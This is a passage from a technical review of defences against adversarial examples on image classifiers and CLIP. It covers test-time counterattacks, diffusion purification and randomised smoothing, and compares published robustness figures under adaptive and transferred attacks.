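The defence scored 79.2% in its designers' tests because it makes the model highly confident almost everywhere. This flattens the loss, leaving little signal for attacks that use gradients or confidence scores. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% with and without the defence. Transferring APGD attacks from the base model lowered both figures to 63.7%.

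The transferred attack was the strongest against this defence, but it made Hedge Defense look far more robust than it was. Croce and colleagues therefore recommend both transferring attacks from the base model and attacking the whole system. They still consider adaptive defences a promising line of research.

### What a robust base model could offer a defence

There is a good argument that a defence should work better on a robust model. The pixel changes that most increase the score for a class usually look like noise in an ordinary classifier, but in a robust one they tend to resemble the class itself, as when the attack on Delta2-LLaVA had to make a ball look like a cube. Researchers call these *perceptually aligned gradients*. A defence that follows them would change the image's content in a meaningful way.

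Such a defence could change the image towards each class in turn and choose the class that needs the smallest change. This would help little with an ordinary classifier, because a tiny change is enough to reach almost any class. With a robust classifier, the correct class should need a smaller change than most others, so the base model's robustness would make the defence more effective.

However, the attacker has already moved the image towards a wrong class and could also optimise the distances that the defence compares. Images built to fool only the bare classifier would not test this. Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary method both use the base model's gradients, and neither improved a robust model under strong attack. Better gradients alone are evidently not enough, although neither method compares distances between classes.

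Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, propose a defence that uses the model's features instead. A classifier's last layer gives class $c$ a score of $\beta_c^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features computed by the earlier layers and $\beta_c$ holds the weights for that class. The researchers find the main directions $u_i$ in which these features vary over the training data, and the amount of variation $\lambda_i$ along each one. They then rate each direction:

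$$s_c(u_i)=\lambda_i\,(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$$

The defence keeps the directions with the highest ratings for each class and removes the rest from the last layer. A direction with variation 4 and weight 0.5 gets a rating of 1, while one with variation 0.5 and weight 1 gets 0.5, even though the class depends on it more heavily. The idea is that a small change by an attacker matters less along a direction in which ordinary images already vary widely.

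The developer changes the last layer once, so inference is no slower and an attacker can compute exact gradients as easily as for the base model. This avoids the problems that made the nine adaptive defences hard to test. Singh and colleagues report consistent gains on four image datasets under both transferred and adaptive attacks, but these results do not show that the gains compound.

Their theory gives some reason to expect this. They prove a lower bound on the robustness of a set of features, with a penalty that grows with how quickly the features can change as the image changes. An ordinary model's features can change very quickly, so the bound may fall below zero and guarantee nothing. Adversarial training should reduce the penalty.

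But the theory does not show that removing directions helps. In the version of the method that uses the ratings above, no rating is negative and the penalty does not depend on how many directions remain, so the guarantee is highest when the model keeps them all. The theory helps in choosing which directions to keep if some must be removed. The evidence that removing them improves robustness comes from the experiments.

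### Counterattacks on ordinary and hardened CLIP

Since 2025, much of the work on test-time defences has moved to CLIP. This model turns an image and captions such as "a photo of a dog" into lists of numbers called embeddings, then picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. It can therefore classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on. Adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, so a defence that leaves the model unchanged is attractive.

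Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. They take this as a sign that the attack has trapped the image in a bad region. Their defence, test-time counterattacks (TTC), uses PGD to push it out:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder and $x$ is its input image. The defence does not have access to the correct label, so it moves the embedding as far as it can from its starting point. If random noise already moves the embedding far enough, the image is probably clean and the defence stops there.

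Unusually, Xing and colleagues tested the defence on both ordinary and hardened models. TeCoA is CLIP fine-tuned to match attacked images to the correct captions, and PMG-AFT adds terms that keep the model close to the original. FARE is the method used to harden FARE-LLaVA's encoder. The attacks were 10-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, and the table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets.

| Base model | Clean accuracy | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with TTC | Gain in points | Share of attack's damage recovered |
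|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.51 | 2.70 | 39.17 | 36.47 | 62% |
| FARE | 51.02 | 20.00 | 33.85 | 13.85 | 45% |
| TeCoA | 40.25 | 26.54 | 29.06 | 2.52 | 18% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30 | 28.76 | 30.81 | 2.05 | 15% |

The last column divides the gain by the difference between clean and attacked accuracy without the defence. The hardened models gain less even by this measure, so a ceiling effect does not fully explain their smaller gains. TeCoA had almost 14 points to recover, and the defence recovered less than a fifth of them. The odds of a correct answer follow the same order, rising 23-fold for CLIP, about twofold for FARE and by little more than a tenth for the other two.

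Xing and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning makes an encoder much less sensitive to small changes in pixels. This protects the encoder because an attacker can no longer move the embedding far, but the defence also relies on moving the embedding, so it has less effect. FARE preserved more sensitivity than TeCoA and PMG-AFT, which fits both its lower base robustness and its larger gain from the defence.

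This is the reverse of the argument from aligned gradients. A robust model may give a defence better directions for changing an image, but it also responds less to a change of a given size. A larger counterattack might make up for that. Repeating the test on each hardened model with several counterattack budgets would show how much of the substitution comes from insensitivity.

The PCAM dataset slightly exaggerates the contrast. It contains tissue images in only two classes, and CLIP classifies 52% of the clean images correctly, barely better than guessing. The attack reduces this to almost zero and TTC returns it to 53%, a gain of nearly 53 points. Leaving PCAM out lowers CLIP's average gain by only about one point, so it does not change the overall result.

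Xing and colleagues also adapted the anti-adversary method to CLIP, and robust accuracy rose from 2.70% to 12.01%. The defence therefore corrected some wrong labels, which it should not do if every step increases confidence in the model's first answer. Its steps may have been large enough to overshoot.

### Adaptive attacks on the CLIP defences

In Xing and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knew the base model but not the defence. Their appendix describes an adaptive attack but gives no results. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) ran an adaptive attack against TTC on ordinary CLIP, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. TTC's robust accuracy, averaged over six datasets, fell from 16.46% to 1.28%. Most of the gain on the fragile base model therefore depended on the attacker not knowing the defence, as with Hedge Defense. It is unknown whether the small gains on TeCoA and PMG-AFT would remain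 under such an attack or turn into losses.

Su and Balogh's own defence compares an image's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the image has been attacked, the differences tend to point in the same direction, and the defence shifts the embedding along the average difference. On 13 datasets, the defended model scored 80.94% on attacked images but 60.20% on clean ones.

The model classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen. Su and Balogh traced this to the attack, which uses the correct label to choose how to change each image. The direction of the change therefore reveals the label, and the defence can infer the label from it. When they let the attack change each pixel by up to half of the full range, accuracy rose further, to 88.74% on six datasets. An attacker allowed changes that large could turn every image solid grey, so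 the high accuracy reflects the choice of attack.

An attack that aimed for a particular wrong class, and so revealed less about the right one, reduced accuracy to 35.44%, and the strongest adaptive attack reduced it to 7.21%. Without any runtime defence, CLIP models fine-tuned with TeCoA and PMG-AFT score 6.8% and 7.6% on the same six datasets under 10-step PGD with the same budget. The defence thus gives ordinary CLIP about as much robustness as fine-tuning does, with much higher accuracy on clean images (about 57%, compared with 33% to 34%). Su and Balogh leave combining the defence with fine-tuning to future work.

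Other defences rely on random noise. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), *AOM* averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image and moves the image's embedding towards that average. Brahma and Biswas, in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, compare how far the embedding moves under two levels of noise, and correct the embedding if the difference looks suspicious. With an attack budget of 4/255, they report 48.73% robust accuracy over 15 datasets, compared with 21.45% for TTC. They compare their defence with fine-tuned CLIP but don't test the two together.

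Their attacks also seem to have been too weak. On CIFAR-10, the defended model scored 46.31% against 100-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, but 77.77% against 10-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher at 4/255, and the attack at that budget must have missed many changes that would have fooled the model. Brahma and Biswas suggest that larger perturbations give their detector a clearer signal. That may well be true of ordinary PGD, but an attacker who knew about the detector could choose smaller perturbations.

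*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) treats it as established that an image's response to noise can reliably separate clean from attacked images. This calls for caution because Su and Balogh's adaptive attacks manipulated a similar signal, the response to flips and rotations. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports an average gain of 52.41 points at 1/255 and states that its attackers do not know about the defence.

Several papers build on TTC. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses several views of the image to guide the counterattack. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) makes the counterattack explore more directions, which raises average robust accuracy by 9.80 points over TTC under 10-step PGD. It also tests its defence against AutoAttack, but that attack is not designed to break adaptive defences.

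Even the ranking of these defences depends on the test. In Xing and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, TTC scored 28.75% and the anti-adversary method scored 12.39%. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which used a different version of CLIP, reports 18.4% for TTC and 78.5% for the anti-adversary method on the same dataset.

No published test appears to apply an adaptive attack to one of these defences on both ordinary and fine-tuned CLIP. TTC on FARE would be the most useful case to try first, because FARE is the only hardened model in Xing and colleagues' comparison that gained much from TTC. If that gain held under an adaptive attack while ordinary CLIP's fell to around one point, TTC would be compounding the base model's robustness, whereas it now appears to substitute for it.

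## Diffusion purification before ordinary and robust classifiers

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can also clean an image before a classifier receives it. This makes an ordinary classifier considerably more robust, though the gain is much smaller than early tests suggested. But it can make a classifier that has already had adversarial training less robust. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested two such classifiers and found that purification lowered the robustness of both, with a larger loss for the more robust one.

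### Adding noise and removing it

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to ordinary images and teaching a network to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, apply the same process to an image that may have been attacked. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

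1. Mix the image with random noise, up to a chosen time $t^*$.
2. Run the learned denoising process back from $t^*$ to 0. Each small step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

The first step needs only one calculation:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked image, $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1. In their main CIFAR-10 test, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.9 and gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, and on that scale a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is about five times that limit.

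The noise still does not hide the attack completely, because small changes add up over many pixels. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget, the image moves about 3.3 units in one direction, while the noise typically moves it only 0.32 units in that direction. The denoising network has to remove the rest of the attack, and a white-box attacker can look for changes that the network will not remove.

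A larger $t^*$ removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as $t^*$ increases. They also prove that, with high probability, the purified image $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \le \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*),$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. The bound is lowest at $t^*=0$, when the purifier does nothing. It therefore describes the cost of adding noise but not the benefit. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

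Steering the denoising process towards the input image preserves more of the picture, but it can also preserve the attack. When Lee and Kim tested a purifier called GDMP, one form of steering raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but lowered robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%. Under a weaker attack that used a differentiable substitute for the purifier, robust accuracy was about 75% in both cases.

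### DiffPure under stronger attacks

An attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results can take an impractical amount of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation to recover the gradient. The recovered gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient directly through a denoising process shortened from 100 steps to about 20.

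These are the results for DiffPure in front of an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | How the attacker gets the gradient | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Differentiable substitute for the purifier | 81.4 |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.4 |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6 |
| AutoAttack | Shortened process | 63.6 |
| PGD | Shortened process | 46.8 |

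The choice of attack matters as well as the gradient. PGD was much stronger than AutoAttack against this randomised purifier when both used the shortened process.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, went further and computed the full gradient, saving memory by recalculating intermediate results as needed. They measured 45.8%. Doubling the number of random draws or attack steps did not meaningfully lower this figure, so their attack had probably reached its limit.

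DiffPure gives substantial robustness to an ordinary classifier, which scores about 0% under attack without a defence. But in Lee and Kim's tests, an adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture scored 66.0% under PGD with no purifier.

### Purification in front of hardened classifiers

Nie and colleagues also placed DiffPure in front of a classifier that other researchers had adversarially trained with extra data. They report that the combination was more robust than either defence alone under both a per-pixel budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. They used AutoAttack with adjoint gradients.

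Even if those gains were real, the two defences had almost no room to compound. In their measurements at 8/255, DiffPure raised a large ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from about 0% to 71.3%, cutting the attack's success rate by a factor of about 3.5. A hardened classifier of the same size scored 68.6% alone. The same reduction in attack success would raise its accuracy to 91%, almost equal to its accuracy on clean images.

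Lee and Kim ran a similar test with PGD and exact gradients. One of their two hardened classifiers was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The other, by Gowal and colleagues, was trained partly on artificially generated images. The table adds their results for an ordinary classifier whose inputs they purified with two versions of the denoising process. The table's zero for that classifier comes from tests by Croce and colleagues at the same budget of 8/255.

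| Base classifier | No purifier | $t^*=0.1$ | $t^*=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 0 | 37.2 to 44.8 | 50.4 to 51.3 |
| TRADES | 55.3 | 54.0 (−1.3) | 51.5 (−3.8) |
| Gowal | 69.0 | 58.2 (−10.8) | 53.0 (−16.1) |

Purification helps the ordinary classifier a lot and harms the most robust one a lot. With $t^*=0.2$, all three end up between 50% and 53%. The two hardened classifiers started 13.7 points apart and finished 1.5 points apart, so the purifier seems to set a limit on the whole system that is nearly the same for each classifier. That would explain why it helps classifiers below the limit and harms those above it.

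The attacks were not equally strong for every system. The Gowal classifier's undefended score of 69.0% seems to come from PGD with 20 steps, while Lee and Kim used 200 steps against purifiers. AutoAttack lowers that score to 66.1%, which reduces the loss from purification at $t^*=0.1$ from 10.8 points to 7.9. If the undefended TRADES score fell by the same amount, the small loss for TRADES would become a small gain. The purified systems were also tested on only 512 images, which gives a sampling error of about 2 points. The interference is therefore clear for the Gowal classifier but uncertain for TRADES at the lower noise level.

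Lee and Kim used a fast version of the purifier with five denoising steps, which let them compute exact gradients. A slower purifier might do less damage, but with the ordinary classifier, full DiffPure scored only 2 points higher than the best five-step version. Their table does not give clean accuracy for the combined systems, so some of the loss could come from mistakes that purification causes even without an attack.

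The different gradients probably explain much of the disagreement with Nie and colleagues. Lee and Kim found a similar reversal with SODEF, whose apparent gain Croce and colleagues had already found to be a loss. Under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, SODEF appeared to raise its base model's score from 53.7% to 57.8%, but with directly computed gradients the score fell to 49.3%. For DiffPure, the gradient explanation remains an inference, because Lee and Kim did not repeat Nie and colleagues' combination with the same hardened classifier.

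### Why a purifier might weaken a hardened classifier

Lee and Kim report the loss without explaining it. If $g$ is the purifier, the distance between its output and the clean image has two possible sources:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-x\| \le \|g(x)-x\| + \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|$$

The first term on the right is the change the purifier makes to a clean image, and the second is how far the attack moves the purifier's output. A hardened classifier may lose its protection if the total distance exceeds its training budget.

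Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that a diffusion purifier pulls images towards its own training data. Classifiers often train on recoloured or rotated images, but diffusion models usually do not, because they would learn to generate unnatural pictures. The purifier may therefore change an unusual image that the classifier could have recognised.

ImageNet pictures purified by DiffPure scored 25.5 decibels for similarity to the originals. This corresponds to a typical change of about 13/255 per pixel value, more than three times the usual attack budget of 4/255 for this dataset. Much of the change is probably altered texture, which should do less harm than an equally large change chosen by an attacker.

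Chen and Lu used only non-adaptive attacks, so their work does not show that unfamiliar images cause the interference. Lee and Kim's results give a small reason to doubt this explanation. The Gowal classifier had trained on generated images, which might have made purified images more familiar, yet it lost more robustness than the TRADES classifier did.

**Magnified attacks.** The evidence for this cause is stronger, but it comes from simpler purifiers. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested networks that remove an attack in a single pass, without diffusion. They attacked the purifier and classifier together and measured the total change to each image's pixels. The attacked images were an average distance of 7.51 from the originals before purification and 18.68 afterwards, about 2.5 times as far.

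That distance includes any changes the purifier would make without an attack. But those changes did little harm, since one hardened classifier scored 82.4% on clean images without a purifier and between 82.4% and 82.6% with the three purifiers. Under PGD, the same purifiers lowered its accuracy from 43.3% to between 7.9% and 27.4%. The attacker evidently used the purifier to make changes that the classifier could have resisted if they had reached it directly.

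Denoising can turn the same image into slightly different pictures, and the classifier may misread some of them. When Lee and Kim combined the results of 40 purification runs with an ordinary classifier at $t^*=0.2$, clean accuracy rose by 8.2 points but robust accuracy stayed about the same. These random errors therefore reduce accuracy on clean images, but they do not seem to be the main reason that attacks succeed. The purifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested interfered badly with the classifier even though they added no noise at inference.

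Randomness in the denoising process also helps the defence a little. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy with a random process and 39.9% with a deterministic one. In the stronger tests by Li and colleagues, the figures were 45.8% and 41.2%. Most of the gap that Nie and colleagues found came from randomness making the attack less effective than it could have been.

These experiments do not establish why diffusion purification weakened the Gowal classifier. A tester could measure both terms of the inequality while attacking the purifier and classifier together, then retrain the classifier on purified images. If retraining restored its robustness, the likely cause would be that purified images were unfamiliar to the classifier. If robustness stayed low and the second term was large, magnification would be the more likely cause.

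### Training purifiers against attacks on the whole system

Zhou and colleagues suspected that their purifiers failed partly because they had been trained only on attacks against the classifier, not on attacks designed to get through the purifier as well. Retraining two of the purifiers on attacks against the whole system helped, but the purifier-classifier combinations were still less robust than the classifiers alone.

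Their method, JATP, also trains the purifier to resist manipulation. Each training step includes an attack on the whole system, designed to disrupt the features in one of the classifier's internal layers. The purifier then learns to produce an image close to the original that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier does not change. A variant, JATP′, trains the purifier and a classifier together, then uses the purifier with other classifiers.

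The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The three classifiers had different forms of adversarial training, and none was trained with the purifiers. APE-G, HGD and NRP are the earlier purifiers.

| Classifier | No purifier | APE-G | HGD | NRP | JATP | JATP′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.3 | 27.4 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| MMA | 43.6 | 29.0 | 9.1 | 16.6 | 41.7 | 42.8 |
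| MART | 48.5 | 34.3 | 11.0 | 21.3 | 46.8 | 48.3 |

Training against the whole system removed almost all the interference but did not produce a clear gain. With JATP′, the classifiers scored between 0.7 points lower and 0.6 points higher than they did without a purifier. A developer who already has one of these classifiers would gain almost no robustness by adding the purifier.

The results cannot show how the purifier's effect depends on base robustness, because the classifiers were only about 5 points apart and none was an ordinary classifier. They also don't show how well the JATP′ purifier works with the classifier it was trained alongside. That pair could be more robust, since the two networks could have adapted to each other.

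Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to diffusion. DiffPure's model has learned to remove noise added to clean images, but at inference it receives attacked images with added noise and has to treat the attack as ordinary noise. Li and colleagues' model, ADBM, fine-tunes an existing diffusion model on noisy images that also contain an attack. The attack is at full strength at the start of the denoising process and fades to nothing by the end, so the network learns to remove it while denoising.

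ADBM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's, with similar clean accuracy. This shows that training a purifier on attacks can help under strong evaluation, but because the comparison is between two purifiers, it does not establish that ADBM would help a robust classifier.

### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

How purification compares with adversarial training depends on the dataset. Lee and Kim designed a purifier that repeats purification eight times, with less noise in the early rounds, and combines ten runs. In front of ordinary classifiers, it scored about 10 points below adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 11 points below on SVHN. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it scored 42.2%, while the best adversarially trained model in their comparison scored 39.1%.

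*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.2% on ImageNet at the same budget. Its purifier adds much more noise than DiffPure does, then steers the image back towards the original input. To avoid restoring the attack, it aims for a random point a short distance from that input and stops steering before the denoising ends. Purifying an image takes 1.1 seconds on one H100 processor, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's method.

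The improvement in robustness is less certain than the improvement in speed. Nguyen and colleagues claim a gain of 2.07 points over the previous best result, which appears to be Lee and Kim's 42.2%. They measured their main result with AutoAttack, whereas Lee and Kim's figure came from PGD. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, so a fair comparison needs the same attack on both purifiers.

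The newer work offers little evidence on whether purification helps robust classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues list three pre-trained classifiers of different architectures and sizes, but mention no adversarially trained ones. They treat adversarial training as a competing defence, as do Li and colleagues in their paper on ADBM.

The combination is still worth testing because a classifier hardened against one kind of attack can be vulnerable to another. Nie and colleagues found that a classifier trained against per-pixel changes scored 4.8% when the attacker slightly distorted the image's geometry, while DiffPure with an ordinary classifier scored 55.0%. The DiffPure figure is probably too high because the attack used adjoint gradients, but Li and colleagues also found that ADBM was much more robust than adversarial training against unfamiliar attacks.

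A purifier might therefore help a hardened classifier against geometric distortions while weakening it against the pixel changes it was trained on. NADD would be practical for testing this because it needs fewer than 40 denoising steps and its designers can compute the full gradient. A tester could attack an ordinary classifier and a hardened one with both pixel changes and geometric distortions, with and without NADD in front of each classifier.

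## Random noise and majority voting

The benefit of voting over noisy copies of an image depends on how accurately the base model classifies those copies. Voting improves accuracy if the model is usually right about them and reduces it if the model is usually wrong. Accuracy on noisy copies is different from robustness to attacks, and there is much less evidence that voting helps more when the base model is robust to attacks.

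### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose when every pixel value of the image $x$ receives independent Gaussian noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

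Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability of the top class. If $p$ is above one half, no attack with an $\ell_2$ size below $R$ can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. This version of the formula assumes that all the remaining probability goes to a single rival class. The full theorem gives a larger radius when several classes share it. With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is:

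| $p$ | $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | Certified radius $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |

For scale, an attack of size 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

The guarantee holds because an attack only moves the centre of the distribution of noisy copies. For a change $\delta$, the probability of the right class is at least $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$, which reaches one half when $\|\delta\|=R$. Cohen and colleagues prove that $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

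This guarantee doesn't depend on running an attack, so a tester doesn't have to worry that the attack was too weak. The usual score is *certified accuracy*, the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Measuring it requires a good estimate of $p$, so Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. They allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Prediction alone takes 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

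The radius grows faster with $p$ for models that already do well under noise. With $\sigma=0.5$, raising $p$ from 0.60 to 0.70 adds 0.14 to the radius, while raising $p$ from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 0.55. The benefit appears to compound only when noise robustness is measured as a probability. When it is measured in standard deviations, as $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, each unit adds the same amount to the radius.

The certified radius also doesn't measure how much smoothing improved robustness, because it doesn't account for how robust the base model already was. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier returns the same classifier, so smoothing adds nothing to its robustness even if its certified radius is large.

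### Why voting magnifies an advantage

In practice, the smoothed classifier takes a vote among a limited number of noisy copies. If each of 11 independent votes is correct with probability $p$, the chance of a correct majority is

$$\sum_{t=6}^{11}\binom{11}{t}p^t(1-p)^{11-t}.$$

| One vote correct | Majority correct | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | −15 | 0.5 |
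| 60% | 75% | +15 | 2 |
| 70% | 92% | +22 | 5 |
| 90% | 99.97% | +10 | About 380 |

Voting therefore increases an existing advantage when measured in odds. In percentage points, the gain grows at first and then shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The calculation assumes the right answer needs more than half the votes, though with many classes it can win with fewer.

The votes on a given image are independent because each copy receives fresh noise, but every copy contains the same attack. An adaptive attacker looks for a change that pushes $p$ below one half, after which adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and $p$ is 90% before the attack. An attack of size 0.5 can lower $p$ to 61% at worst, and the majority of 11 votes is still right 78% of the time. An attack of size 1.0 could lower $p$ to 24% on the most vulnerable base model consistent with the original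 90%, and the majority would then be right only 3% of the time.

Average accuracy on noisy copies can also be a misleading guide to how much voting will help. If a model always recognises 60 of 100 attacked images under noise and never recognises the other 40, then 60% of its votes are correct, but majority voting leaves its accuracy at 60%.

### Training the base model for smoothing

Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) added adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier. For each training image, they used an attack to lower the average probability of the correct class over several noise draws, then trained the base model on noisy copies of the attacked image.

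The table compares two ImageNet models, both trained and tested with $\sigma=0.5$. It gives accuracy in per cent, and the radius 0 figures are ordinary accuracy with smoothing.

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 |
| Noise and attacks on the smoothed classifier | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points but raised certified accuracy by 3 to 8 points, with larger gains at larger radii. The tests used 500 images, so the 6-point gain at radius 1.0 is about 30 images. On CIFAR-10, the new models' certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models under attack. A weak attack cannot explain this difference, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robustness and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

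These results show that a better-prepared base model makes a better smoothed classifier, but not that smoothing adds more to a more robust model, because the comparison leaves out the two base models' performance without smoothing. The adversarial training also targeted the combined system, so it may not have made the base model more robust on its own.

Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base model instead of the smoothed one. They tested it with and without noise added to the attacked images. The resulting models withstood attacks well without smoothing, but their certified accuracy after smoothing was noticeably lower than with training that attacks the smoothed model. A model that is hard to attack is therefore not necessarily a good base for smoothing. To test whether the gains from training and voting compound, researchers could attack a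 noise-trained model and an ordinary adversarially trained one, both with and without voting.

### Adding a denoiser to an ordinary classifier

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser in front of a classifier, which helps developers who cannot retrain the classifier itself. The system adds noise to copies of the input, removes as much of the noise as it can, classifies the results and takes a majority vote. The denoiser only has to remove the noise that the defender added, whereas DiffPure depends on its denoiser to remove the attack. The certificate covers the denoiser and classifier together as one base model, so it also applies to attacks that try to exploit the denoiser.

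These are the ImageNet results in per cent. "With access" means that the developer could compute the classifier's gradients when training the denoiser. The first column gives the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifiers used at radius 0.5.

| Base model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| With denoiser, no access | 56 | 31 | 12 |
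| With denoiser, with access | 60 | 33 | 14 |
| Classifier trained on noise | 70 | 52 | 39 |

Much of the improvement comes from recovering accuracy on unattacked images, since the ordinary classifier gets only 12% of them right when smoothed without a denoiser. The share of correct answers that have a certificate also rises. At radius 0.5, it is a third for the ordinary classifier without a denoiser, just over half with the better denoiser, and about three-quarters for the noise-trained classifier.

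In 2020, Salman and colleagues got higher certified accuracy by training denoisers to preserve the classifier's answer than by training them to produce the cleanest picture, even though the resulting pictures contained strange artefacts. On CIFAR-10, this gave an ordinary classifier 56% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, close to the 59% of a classifier trained on noisy images. A denoiser would probably add little to a classifier that already handles noise, but they treated noise training as an upper limit and didn't combine the two.

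Later work replaced these custom denoisers with diffusion models. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that denoising in many steps is slow and accumulates errors, so the result can differ substantially from the clean image. The base model then needs to be robust to the denoiser's errors instead of the original noise.

### Models that learn to ignore the randomness

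Training on noise can also make a random defence less effective. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues studied defences that randomly transform each input before classification. They argue that these defences lose their protective effect as the model becomes invariant, meaning that it gives the same answer whatever the transformation. Running an invariant model with the defence is then no different from running it without.

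They illustrate this with two classes of numbers, one centred on −1 and the other on +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier classifies each number by its sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, which pushes many of the numbers to the wrong side of zero. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary to correct for this shift, and a majority vote over many draws averages out the rest of the noise.

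Here are the values their formulas give if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move a number by 0.5:

| System | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, boundary retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

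The defence never raises the share of all inputs answered correctly under attack. Gao and colleagues instead measure robustness by the last column, where the noise helps at first, retraining removes about half of the benefit, and voting removes the rest. The noise appears to help on that measure only because it turns many correct answers into wrong ones before the attack begins. Gao and colleagues similarly say that this kind of robustness results from errors the defence introduces.

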